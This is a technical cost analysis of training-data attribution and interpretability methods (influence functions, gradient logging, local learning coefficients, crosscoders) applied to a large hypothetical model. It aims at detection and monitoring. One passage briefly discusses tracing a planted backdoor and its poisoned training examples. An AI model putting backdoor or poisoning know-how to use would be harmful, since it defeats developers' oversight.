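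That is a reasonable argument for the substitute, but it comes from a small model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the test shows that EOGP preserves much of EK-FAC's ranking among 1,000 candidate examples, but not whether that ranking correctly predicts what retraining would do.

Adding up individual scores is also a simplification. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may have little effect, while removing both makes the model forget it. *GRASP* (2026) points out that developers normally keep or remove whole slices of data, and proposes predicting a slice's effect directly from compressed features instead of summing its documents' scores. Tracing a batch has the same problem, since thousands of similar passages may together have produced a change that none produced alone.

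### Recording gradients during training

A separate pass repeats work that training has already done. The backward pass produces x and δ for every token in the batch, and the program then combines them into one average gradient. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes software that intercepts x and δ before they are combined, compresses them much as LoGra does, and saves a short record for each example. The software also collects the statistics needed for a curvature correction, so it doesn't need a second pass.

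On a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this added 2.6% to training time, about two-thirds of it from the curvature statistics. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it added 11.3%. LogIX can also record during training, and its fastest configuration added 10.7% on the smaller model and 27.0% on the larger one. Its default configuration needs an extra pass for curvature and added 148% on the smaller model.

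If these percentages held for MAI-Base-1, recording gradients during pretraining would cost between $0.4 million and $1.9 million, compared with $17 million for a separate pass. But the tests were much smaller than pretraining and used LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. The 1-billion-parameter runs lasted 200 steps on a single processor, with eight sequences of 128 tokens in each batch. The two models also used different number formats, so it is unclear whether the overhead grew because of model size.

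The arithmetic should not be a serious obstacle. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, reducing x and δ to 64 numbers each takes about 2.1 million operations per token, or 0.5% of the 403 million needed to train the layer. Most of the delay probably comes from organising many small operations. In the larger model, Nautiyal found that Traceprop's work at each step took about 45 milliseconds on the CPU and 14 on the GPU. Grouping the operations made this work 1.4 times as fast when measured alone, but barely changed the total training time.

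The evidence on accuracy is more limited. On a tiny transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop had an LDS of 0.641, against 0.639 for the best version of LogIX, a difference well within the margin of error. On a 160-million-parameter model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, every method scored below 0.1, and the test could not distinguish between them. Nautiyal suggests that a pretrained model barely depends on any single fine-tuning example, which leaves little for an attribution method to detect.

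Two further tests are discouraging for safety work. One used a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Comparing the model's internal representations of different texts picked out the poisoned training examples better than any gradient method did, though the backdoor run failed one of its checks, so the paper doesn't give exact scores. In the other test, which looked for mislabelled examples, the size of each example's gradient worked as well as the best influence score. Backdoors are among the things developers would most like to trace to their source, and on this evidence they should first try the methods that need less compute.

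### Following the training path

Influence functions use only the final weights. Path-following methods use information from along the run, which makes them a closer match for developmental questions.

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the simplest. It applies the one-step formula from the start of this section at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results:

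score = Σ (learning rate × gᵢ·q), with both gradients computed at each checkpoint.

TracIn needs only the model weights from each checkpoint, but it normally requires another pass over the data for each one. In timings from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), one version of TracIn took 20 minutes per checkpoint, while EK-FAC took about 132 minutes for a single checkpoint. At those speeds, TracIn would lose its time advantage at about seven checkpoints. For MAI-Base-1, using ten checkpoints would require ten passes and cost about $170 million.

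Recording the gradients during training would avoid those passes. The log would contain each passage's compressed gradient from when the model trained on it, so researchers would only need to compute the query's gradient at a checkpoint saved near that step and compress it with the same matrices. Doing this for the 555 checkpoints in the earlier replay example would mean reading about 1.1 petabytes of weights, which would take two hours at Lablup's measured speed. Nobody seems to have tried this at scale. In one small run with GPT-2, Nautiyal found that gradients recorded during training predicted the results of retraining at least as well as gradients from the final checkpoint, although the difference was within the noise.

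In-Run Data Shapley also works during training. At each step it estimates how much every example in the batch contributed to performance on a set of validation texts, and keeps only running totals. This takes little extra compute, but developers have to choose the validation texts before training begins. To study a behaviour they discover later, they would need to replay the run from saved checkpoints.

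TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley add up immediate effects, but leave out how a small change early in training can alter every later update, with an effect that fades or grows as training continues. SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) approximates this longer-term effect by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative of the final result through the actual sequence of updates, which requires replaying the whole run.

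AdamW-influence carries each example's effect forward through the later updates and accounts for how AdamW scales them. It requires the optimizer's running averages at every step. AdamW scales each weight separately, which conflicts with random projection because projection mixes many weights into each number it stores. Liu and colleagues' software can instead store a random selection of individual gradient entries and the running averages for the same weights.

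| Method | Records needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Weights from several checkpoints | One pass over the data per checkpoint |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Running totals for each example | A small addition to training, if the validation texts are ready |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints from each segment | Gradients and curvature for each segment |
| AdamW-influence | Gradients and optimizer averages from every step, possibly for selected weights | A calculation backwards through the stored steps |
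| MAGIC | Checkpoints, data order and optimizer state for an exact replay | At least one replay of the whole run |

Liu and colleagues tested several of these methods by repeating one training run 50 times with the same starting weights and data order, leaving out a different sequence each time. They then measured the change in loss on 64 other texts. For GPT-2, the measured changes had a correlation of 0.845 with AdamW-influence's predictions and 0.833 with MAGIC's. These figures are much higher than the LDS results, partly because the LDS compares a method's predictions with the results of training new models on different data, whereas this test measures the effect of one sequence in one particular run. That effect is closer to what someone studying a model's development wants to know.

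However, each run used only 512 sequences in batches of 32, so training lasted 16 steps and small errors had little time to build up. A frontier run has hundreds of thousands of steps, and a single passage makes up a tiny fraction of a batch.

A developer with deterministic training could still check predictions over shorter stretches. With checkpoints 404 steps apart, replaying MAI-Base-1 from one to the next costs about $31,000. Researchers could remove a group of related passages near the start of the interval, replay it, and compare the result with the saved checkpoint at the end. Fifty tests would cost about $1.5 million. They would detect only effects that appear within a few hundred steps, and each group would have to be large enough to distinguish its effect from the amplified effects of tiny numerical differences.

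## Measuring the loss landscape around a checkpoint

Influence functions use the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of training data. Researchers in developmental interpretability also study the shape of the loss for its own sake. They move a checkpoint's weights slightly in many ways and record how the loss changes. This requires only the saved weights, not the optimizer state or any record of individual batches. Keeping a thousand checkpoints of MAI-Base-1 at two bytes per weight would take 1.9 petabytes and cost about $38,000 a month, so storage is a minor expense for this work.

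### The local learning coefficient

Consider all the weight settings near a checkpoint whose loss is within a small tolerance t of the checkpoint's own loss. They fill some volume of weight space, which shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, as the exponent in this relationship:

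volume ≈ constant × t^λ

Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor in some models. A high LLC therefore means the data constrain the weights in many directions, and many different settings would do almost equally well when it is low.

For a model with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the acceptable settings form a disc whose area is proportional to t, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead (w₁ + w₂)², raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The acceptable settings then form a long strip whose width is proportional to √t, and λ is ½. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½, a direction in which it rises only as the fourth power adds ¼, and a flat direction, in which it stays constant, adds nothing. If the loss rose quadratically in every direction, a model with d parameters would have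 an LLC of d/2, but neural networks have many flat or nearly flat directions, so their LLC is lower.

Nobody can measure a volume in billions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample weight settings w around the checkpoint w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average loss over n examples. The first term favours settings with low loss, and β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly. The second term keeps the samples near the checkpoint, and γ sets the strength of this localization. The LLC estimate is

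nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

with β set to 1/log n.

To see why this counts directions, suppose that the loss rises as ½μu² when the weights move a distance u in one direction. Without localization, the sampled values of u have variance 1/(nβμ), so the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, whatever the curvature μ. With localization, the contribution becomes

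½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

Directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ) count almost fully toward the estimate, and much flatter ones hardly count. The estimate therefore depends on the chosen temperature and localization as well as on the model.

The usual way to draw the samples is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

new w = w − (η/2) × [nβ × gradient + γ × (w − w*)] + random noise with variance η

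Here η is the step size, and the gradient comes from a small batch of text. Each run, or chain, starts at the checkpoint and usually takes a few hundred steps or more. Researchers may discard the first steps as a warm-up and treat each later step as a draw. A draw takes about as much compute as a training step on the same batch, and the LLC estimate can reuse the loss SGLD computed for that batch.

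### Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions

The same draws can also show which quantities change together. Suppose the training data shift slightly, so that the loss becomes L + h·ΔL, where h is a small number. Settings whose loss rises become less likely, and the average value of any measured property φ changes. The rate of change at h = 0 is the susceptibility:

susceptibility = −nβ × Cov(φ, ΔL)

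The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together across the samples. Researchers can use one set of samples to calculate the response to any data shift whose effect on the loss they have recorded.

A Bayesian influence function (BIF) applies this idea to a single training example. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the influence of example i as

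BIF = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example and φ is normally the loss on a query. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving the example more weight in training should improve the model's predictions on the query. The method needs no inverse Hessian, and it works at any checkpoint, including one far from a minimum of the loss. When the loss is a simple quadratic bowl, the leading term equals the damped influence function from the previous section, with γ as the damping.

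A language model computes a separate loss for every token, so one set of draws gives the influence between every pair of tokens in the scored text. Kreer and colleagues found that the strongest correlations in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia were between words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three".

### The cost of one checkpoint

Suppose researchers run C chains of T draws each, with m tokens in each batch, and also score s tokens of other text at every draw. Sampling takes 6·N_a operations per token and scoring takes 2·N_a, so the total is

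C·T × (6·N_a·m + 2·N_a·s).

As a share of the 6·N_a·D operations used in training, this is

C·T × (m + s/3) / D.

The size of the model cancels out if larger models don't need more draws. In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus, a research organisation that develops these methods, reported that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often gave consistent results even in models with billions of parameters, though consistent results may still be wrong.

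For MAI-Base-1, suppose we run four chains of 500 draws, the same numbers Kreer and colleagues used in their speed tests. Suppose also that each batch contains 64 passages of 4,096 tokens, and that the influence measurement also scores 1,000 passages of that length at every draw.

| Measurement | Share of training computation | One checkpoint | A thousand checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC of the whole model | 0.0017% | $300 | $300,000 |
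| LLC and influence among 1,000 passages | 0.011% | $1,800 | $1.8 million |

One LLC estimate takes as much computation as four steps of pretraining. A thousand estimates, or one every 224 steps, would take 1.7% of the training compute, and adding influence scores would raise the share to 11%. Using 400 draws in total would cut all these figures by four-fifths. The actual share of cluster time would be somewhat higher, because batches this small make poor use of a large cluster and each chain has to take its steps in sequence.

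Scoring takes five times as much computation as sampling, so it limits how much text researchers can study. Running the model over all 30 trillion training tokens at each of 2,000 draws would take about 670 times as much computation as training. It would cost $11 billion, compared with $17 million for an EK-FAC pass. BIFs are therefore practical only for a shortlist of passages, which researchers could choose with one of the cheaper gradient methods.

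Measuring parts of the network separately also multiplies the compute required. An LLC for one attention head or expert requires its own chains, in which only that component's weights change, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 23,000 experts. If MAI-Base-1 had 20,000 components and researchers ran the sampling above for each one, measuring a single checkpoint would take 35% of the training budget. Using much less text per component would reduce this.

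### Tuning the sampler and finding the memory

SGLD works only with suitable values for the step size, temperature and localization. Kreer and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for a small image classifier. A search of that size for the LLC of one MAI-Base-1 checkpoint would cost about $12,000. Repeating it at each of a thousand checkpoints would cost $12 million, or 70% of the training budget. Including influence scores would raise the total to $74 million.

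Researchers can avoid most of the tuning by doing it at only a few checkpoints and using the same settings throughout, which also makes the results easier to compare. But the weights and the curvature change greatly during training, so settings that work at the end may be unsuitable near the beginning. Timaeus found that scaling the step for each weight separately, as the optimizer RMSProp does, made the results less sensitive to the settings.

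Sampling also takes more memory than training, according to Timaeus. The sampler has to keep the original weights as a reference point alongside the weights it is changing, and chains that run in parallel each need their own copy of the changing weights. The usual methods of splitting a model across processors still work, and Timaeus's rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. For frontier models, that mostly limits the method to the companies that train them and a few groups with very large clusters.

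The results take little space if researchers store only the losses. In the example above, the loss of every scored token at every draw would take 33 gigabytes per checkpoint. A table of the influence between every pair of those tokens would take 67 terabytes, so it makes more sense to calculate influences from the stored losses as needed.

### Stages, speed and accuracy

The best evidence for the LLC comes from small models. Lau and colleagues found their estimator accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose true LLC is known from theory. These networks have no non-linear operations between layers, so they are a much easier case than a language model. In an image classifier, they found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to a lower LLC, even when most of the training losses had fallen almost to zero.

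Timaeus and its collaborators then tracked the LLC through the training of transformers with about 3 million parameters. The estimates divided training into stages, some of which were not visible in the loss curve. The stages matched what the models were learning, first common pairs of adjacent tokens and later the repeated sequences that induction heads complete. The researchers also estimated the LLC for one attention head at a time and saw heads take on different roles, such as matching brackets, and specialise in code or ordinary text.

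Kreer and colleagues compared the speed of BIFs and EK-FAC on the Pythia models, using four A100 processors to measure the influence of 400 passages on 18 queries. On the largest models, BIFs were about 100 times as fast and used the same amount of processor memory. EK-FAC spent most of its time estimating the curvature from a million passages. It has to do this only once, so BIFs' advantage would shrink with many more queries. On an image classifier with 2 million parameters, where estimating the curvature is quick, EK-FAC was about five times as fast as BIFs.

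The accuracy results are more mixed. On the image classifier, BIFs predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with small training sets and slightly worse with large ones. The scores varied substantially between repeated runs, and Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the test is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of single examples.

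For language models, the only retraining test used Pythia-14M, which the team fine-tuned on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages:

| Method | Correlation with the results of retraining |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Dot product of the two gradients | 0.198 |
| BIF | 0.110 |

All three scores are low and vary widely between cases, but the BIF did worse than multiplying gradients, even after a wide search for good settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the sampling rather than the BIF's definition, and expect better samplers to make up the difference. They may be right, but the hundredfold speed advantage was measured on models for which nobody has checked the scores by retraining.

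### Influence that changes during training

The strongest argument for measuring many checkpoints is that a training example can help a model at one stage and hurt it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. Training on the dog improves the network's predictions for the sparrow while it is learning what animals have in common, but worsens them once it starts to separate mammals from birds.

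Singular learning theory offers an explanation. During a transition, the sampled weights are split between two regions that correspond to two different solutions. If a share p of the samples lies in the first region, the covariance between an example's loss and a query's loss gains an extra term:

p(1 − p) × (difference in the example's loss between the regions) × (difference in the query's loss between the regions)

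This term is largest when the samples are evenly split between the two solutions and the example is one on which the solutions differ most. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, and the examples with the highest peaks should show what the model is learning. The term can also be large enough to reverse the sign of the total.

Retraining supported the prediction in the linear network. Lee and colleagues left out one example at a time and found that the changes in loss over training followed the BIF. They also removed examples for only short periods, which had the largest effect during the peak in influence. However, they chose the sampler settings that agreed best with the retraining results, so part of the match comes from tuning that would be impossible for a frontier model.

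In Pythia language models, the influence between tokens that repeat an earlier sequence began to change around step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000, and then weakened. Other researchers had found that the induction circuit in Pythia develops on a similar schedule. Opening and closing brackets and quotation marks helped the model predict one another very early in training, but this relationship soon reversed. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model, giving repeated sequences extra weight for part of the run. Induction heads formed sooner when they added the weight as the circuit began to form than when they added it earlier.

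A single measurement at the end of training would miss all of these changes. Methods such as TracIn could miss them too, because they add up effects over training, and a helpful effect early on may cancel a harmful one later. Sampling costs about $1,800 per checkpoint, so a developer could afford to measure influence often enough to see the reversals, as long as the estimates were correct.

### A test against a known circuit

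*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The study compared measurements of the loss landscape with a circuit it had identified by other means. It used all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B and the simple task of predicting the correct closing bracket in a string of nested brackets.

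The model has 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately after attention. By removing or altering the outputs of these 144 components, Ji and colleagues found 26 that carry out most of the task. They also found a set of directions that represent which brackets are still open. Removing those directions from the components that write them cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%. This evidence doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, so it is a fair standard for judging the LLC.

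They then asked how far a sampler may move the weights before it is effectively studying a different model. Their main limit was on the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of predicted probabilities differs from another. They counted a sample as local only if this divergence stayed below 0.02 (using natural logarithms) and loss and accuracy barely changed.

Standard SGLD failed this test completely. The table gives results for 48 chains at each setting, covering several components and the whole model at four checkpoints. The last column shows the final model's loss on closing brackets when all its weights could move. That loss was originally 1.38.

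| Sampler setting | Movement relative to typical weight size | Chains ending within the limits | Loss after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library's usual settings, small steps | 3.0 times | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Library's usual settings, larger steps | 6.9 times | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Settings of the study's own SGLD survey | 4.8 times | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong localization | 0.08 times | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

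With the usual settings and small steps, the gradient in effect fine-tuned the model on the test strings, so the sampler found weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. This made the LLC estimate negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, although a true LLC cannot be negative. The estimator assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, but a general language model is not at a minimum for bracket matching.

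Very strong localization kept the samples close enough, but it also overwhelmed the gradient, so the samples carried almost no information about the loss. Ji and colleagues concluded that no choice of settings would fix this and that researchers have to enforce a limit on the samples directly.

That conclusion may be too strong. Their chains took only 160 steps and did not use the RMSProp scaling that Timaeus recommends. They also set γ to 100 in the tests of the usual settings, whereas Kreer and colleagues used values from 300 to 50,000 for language models. If the loss had no effect, each weight would typically end up about 1/√γ from its original value. That distance is about 0.06 when γ is 300 and 0.0045 when γ is 50,000, while typical weights in Pythia-1B are roughly 0.01 to 0.02. The looser setting therefore probably has the same problem, but the tighter one might not. Kreer and colleagues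 used the tighter setting for the Pythia-14M retraining test, and the BIF still did poorly.

Even outside the limits, SGLD's estimates also rose during training along with the model's internal record of the distance to the last open bracket. The correlation was 0.46 after accounting for loss, weight size and training step. But the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the estimates followed a slow trend and could not show when the ability formed.

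### Agreement that depends on the text and the units

To get estimates within the limits, Ji and colleagues used a slower sampler at the final checkpoint. It proposes a random change to one component's weights, measures the effect on the whole test set, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that preserves the intended distribution. They also replaced the ordinary loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which guarantees that the checkpoint is at a minimum.

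The resulting LLC estimates ranked the 144 components in a similar order to ablation, which sets a component's output to zero and measures the change in predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. This weaker result matters because a monitoring method would have to work on natural text. However, the natural sample was small, with 177 closing brackets compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for it.

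The results also depended on how the researchers scaled the random changes. In the main test, they made changes proportional to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. When they gave every weight changes of the same absolute size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text. The higher correlations are encouraging for the method, but their dependence on scaling is troubling for anyone who has to choose a scale in advance. Although the LLC doesn't depend on such choices in theory, the practical estimate does because it uses samples at a finite distance from the checkpoint.

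At these settings, the estimate also ranked the components in nearly the same order as average curvature did, with a correlation of 0.997. The compute-intensive sampling therefore added very little beyond average curvature, which researchers can measure directly.

### Measuring curvature directly

The study's main alternative is to use the Fisher matrix to measure how sensitive the predictions are to each component's weights. A Hessian-vector product gives the change in the gradient along a chosen direction, so a program can use it to calculate the curvature in that direction without writing out the full Hessian.

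Ji and colleagues made several measurements from such products and from forward passes:

- The Fisher trace adds up the curvature in all directions. They estimated it from 64 random directions.
- The spectrum shows how many directions have each level of curvature. They estimated it with four random starting directions and 32 further steps from each. The quadratic part of the LLC estimate follows from it at any temperature, without any sampling.
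- The quartic coefficient measures how far the loss departs from a simple bowl. It requires only forward passes with the weights moved by different amounts.
- The gain Fisher measures how strongly the predictions respond when a component's output is made slightly larger or smaller.

Inside the limits, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and the quartic correction to the LLC estimate was typically a few hundredths of one percent. The strictly local estimate therefore depends almost entirely on curvature.

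Changes in the Fisher trace between checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablation. Most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. Comparing each component's trace with the median ablation effect of all components, instead of its own, still gave a correlation of 0.50. The trace could show that the model was changing, but it was poor at showing which component was responsible.

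The number of strongly curved directions, counted from the spectrum, was more specific to each component. Its correlation with changes in the component's own ablation effect was 0.40, compared with 0.13 for the median of all components. But for the 26 components in the bracket circuit, the correlation was only 0.09. Once those components had formed, they grew more important by responding more strongly along directions that the data already constrained, which doesn't increase the count. A monitor based on this count would miss much of the circuit's growth.

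The gain Fisher did far better, with a correlation of 0.97. This is less impressive than it sounds, because both methods change a component's output. Ablation sets it to zero, while the gain Fisher scales it up or down by a fraction of a percent. The high correlation therefore shows that a small intervention predicts a large one, but not that the geometry of the weights contains information that interventions would miss.

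The table estimates what these measurements would cost for 20,000 components of MAI-Base-1. It assumes that they use the same amounts of text and numbers of samples as in the Pythia-1B study, and that a Hessian-vector product takes twice as much compute as a gradient.

| Measurement | Share of training computation, one checkpoint | One checkpoint | A thousand checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD, two short chains per component | 0.022% | $3,700 | $3.7 million |
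| Slower sampler that accepts or rejects changes | 1.1% | $190,000 | $190 million |
| Fisher trace, spectrum and quartic coefficient | 0.56% | $95,000 | $95 million |
| Gain Fisher | 0.0015% | $250 | $250,000 |

Measuring curvature takes a lot of computation even for small models. By the same count, measuring 144 components at 154 checkpoints would take about 60% as much computation as training Pythia-1B on 300 billion tokens. Ji and colleagues reduced the computation by storing the output of the layers below each component instead of recomputing it, but they also used eight-byte arithmetic, which is much slower than the two-byte arithmetic used in training.

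Mixture-of-experts models would probably need more text as well. The study used about 16,400 tokens for each measurement. MAI-Base-1 routes each token to 8 of its 512 experts, so each expert would process only about 256 of those tokens on average.

### Whether validity is the limit

Computation is not the main obstacle to estimating the LLC of a whole model. Even if researchers needed ten times as many draws as in the example above, estimating it at each of a thousand checkpoints would take 17% of MAI-Base-1's training budget. Computation becomes the main obstacle when they want careful measurements of every component at many checkpoints, or influence scores for the whole training set.

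The harder problem is interpreting the estimates. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose the temperature and localization, which partly define what a BIF measures. Most of the favourable evidence also comes from Timaeus and its collaborators, and much of it from models thousands of times smaller than MAI-Base-1. The less favourable Pythia-1B study covers one model, one artificial task and one family of sampler settings, and the circuit it describes explains only part of the model's behaviour on that task. The study is a serious warning about SGLD at this scale, but it doesn't refute the stages found in smaller transformers.

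Some checks would take very little compute. At each draw, the sampler could record how far the model's predictions had moved from those of the original checkpoint, and researchers could discard chains that had moved too far. They could also repeat the estimate on different text and with different scales, then report only the changes that appear every time.

Even the short replay test from the previous section, which would check an influence estimate by retraining, would cost about $31,000, or 17 times as much as estimating the influence of a thousand passages. A developer that wanted to rely on these measurements would probably have to spend more on testing them than making them.

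## Measuring while training runs, and tracking features across checkpoints

Sampling around a checkpoint requires saved weights, but a developer could also measure a model during training, keep the result and overwrite the weights as usual. A result may be a few kilobytes, compared with 1.92 terabytes for MAI-Base-1's weights at two bytes each. This removes most of the storage cost, but developers have to decide before the run what to measure.

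### In-run measurements, from cheap to expensive

The forward pass computes a loss for every token, and the training program normally averages these losses. Grouping them by language, source or topic before averaging would give a separate curve for each kind of text with almost no extra computation. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) mentions a method called POLCA, which searches loss patterns for sudden improvements shared by similar examples. However, each batch contains new text, so a curve can also rise because the text is harder. Measuring loss on a fixed sample of held-out text avoids this, but takes extra forward passes.

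Gradient and weight norms also take very little compute and storage. Gensyn used them to find a bug in its training code. Other simple statistics can show when the weights change qualitatively. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* describes a fairly sudden change in the shape of the distribution of attention weights in the Pythia models. The change came about 20,000 steps into runs of about 140,000, in every model size studied.

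The gradient noise scale measures how much the gradients of different examples disagree. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2018 to predict useful batch sizes. If G is the average gradient over all the data and Σ is the covariance of single-example gradients, the average gradient of b examples has an expected squared length of

|G|² + tr(Σ)/b,

where tr(Σ) is the total variance across all the weights. The noise scale is tr(Σ)/|G|², the batch size at which noise and signal contribute equally. In large runs, groups of processors each compute a gradient for part of the batch before averaging. Comparing the squared length of one group's gradient with that of the full average gives two equations, which are enough to find both |G|² and tr(Σ).

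Behavioural tests run the model on fixed prompts and record, for example, how strongly it prefers the right answer to a wrong one. They need to be frequent, because abilities can appear and then disappear. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tracked Pythia-70M's answer to a question about the capital of Japan. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, but it was the top prediction at only 10 of 38 checkpoints and lost that position for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000.

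Behaviour can also lag behind what the model represents internally. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) compared the model's choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the same information from the model's internal activations. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, while the model's choices were still at chance. The readout, the matrix that converts the last activations into a score for each token, was still learning. In small models trained from scratch, a higher learning rate for the readout closed a similar gap sooner and barely changed the final loss. Behavioural tests alone may therefore give too late a date for an ability that develops early in training.

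A probe trained at one checkpoint may fail at another, because the directions that represent information move. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that these directions keep moving after their meaning has settled, and stabilize only late in training. The training program would therefore have to refit each probe at every measurement.

Ablations take the most compute of these measurements because each component needs its own forward passes. They are also the only ones here that test whether the model depends on a component.

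The table shows only the arithmetic these measurements would require at each of MAI-Base-1's 224,000 steps. It assumes 20,000 components, as in the previous section, and activations of 8,192 numbers per token.

| Measured at every step | Storage for the whole run | Extra computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss for 1,000 kinds of text | 0.9 GB | Almost none | Almost none |
| Loss of every training token | 60 TB | Almost none | Almost none |
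| Ten weight and gradient statistics per component | 179 GB | Under 0.0001% | Under $20 |
| Noise scale of each component | 36 GB | 0.001% | $150 |
| Loss of every token in a fixed million-token sample | 448 GB | 0.25% | $42,000 |
| 10,000 test prompts of 200 tokens | 9 GB | 0.5% | $85,000 |
| 100 probes, refitted on the same prompts | 730 GB | Almost none beyond the tests | Almost none |
| Ablation of 100 components on 100,000 tokens | 90 MB | 2.5% | $420,000 |
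| Ablation of all 20,000 components on 16,400 tokens | 18 GB | 82% | $14 million |

Everything except the last row would cost about $550,000 and fill 61 terabytes. Keeping the weights from every step would cost $8.6 million a month. Measuring every 100 steps would cut the cost of ablating every component to $140,000.

The tests would take more processor time than estimated if thousands of processors had to pause for each small test. A developer could instead copy the weights to a separate group of processors and run the tests there while training continued. Copying the weights at every step would require the same 261 gigabytes per second as saving them, so testing every 50 or 100 steps is more practical.

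### Feature dictionaries and crosscoders

None of these measurements can reveal a concept that nobody thought to test for. Looking at individual neurons is not much help, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in the activations that each correspond to one recognisable pattern, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of such features. For an activation vector x, it computes

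f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec.

The first line turns x into a long list of feature strengths, f, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line rebuilds the activation as a sum of the active features' directions. Training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on active features, so that only a few features are active for each token.

Researchers can train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) does this for six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, with 32,768 features per autoencoder. Each autoencoder numbers its features differently, so the features have to be matched across checkpoints. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) match features that activate on the same tokens. This method is imperfect because autoencoders with different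 random seeds learn partly different features, even from the same model. Some features will therefore seem to appear or disappear during training only because they were matched incorrectly.

Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, avoid the matching step. A crosscoder takes the activations of several checkpoints on the same token and computes one shared list of features:

f = ReLU(W₁·x₁ + W₂·x₂ + … + b)

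It then uses a separate decoder for each checkpoint to rebuild that checkpoint's activation from that list. If a feature doesn't exist at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its decoder vector there towards zero. The length of that vector, called the decoder norm, shows how strong the feature is at each stage of training.

### The cost of storing activations

Activations for training a dictionary take up

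tokens × layer width × layers × checkpoints × 2 bytes.

Two bytes per number is a realistic assumption. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes storing the activations for its crosscoders in a 16-bit format.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens and one layer with a width of 4,096. Storing all the activations at once would take

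800 million × 4,096 × 1 × 32 × 2 bytes ≈ 210 terabytes.

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the same 32 checkpoints take up 0.44 terabytes. Activations take up more space than weights when tokens × width × layers exceeds the number of parameters.

Storing these activations would also cost more than computing them and training the crosscoder. Running 32 checkpoints as far as the middle layer takes about 1.8 × 10^20 operations. With 32,768 features, the crosscoder has 8.6 billion parameters and takes another 4 × 10^19 operations to train. At the speed each processor reached in training Llama 3, both steps would take about 150 hours on one H100 and cost $300, while storing the activations would cost $4,200 a month.

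Dictionary training is usually less efficient than that. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 to train a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, and 6 hours for two checkpoints. By the same count of operations, this training ran at about an eighth of the processor's rated speed. At that efficiency, Ge and colleagues' crosscoder would cost about $3,100, still less than a month's storage. It therefore makes sense to keep the weights, compute activations when a study needs them, and delete them afterwards. Some software never stores activations, but it has to repeat the forward passes for every new choice of dictionary settings.

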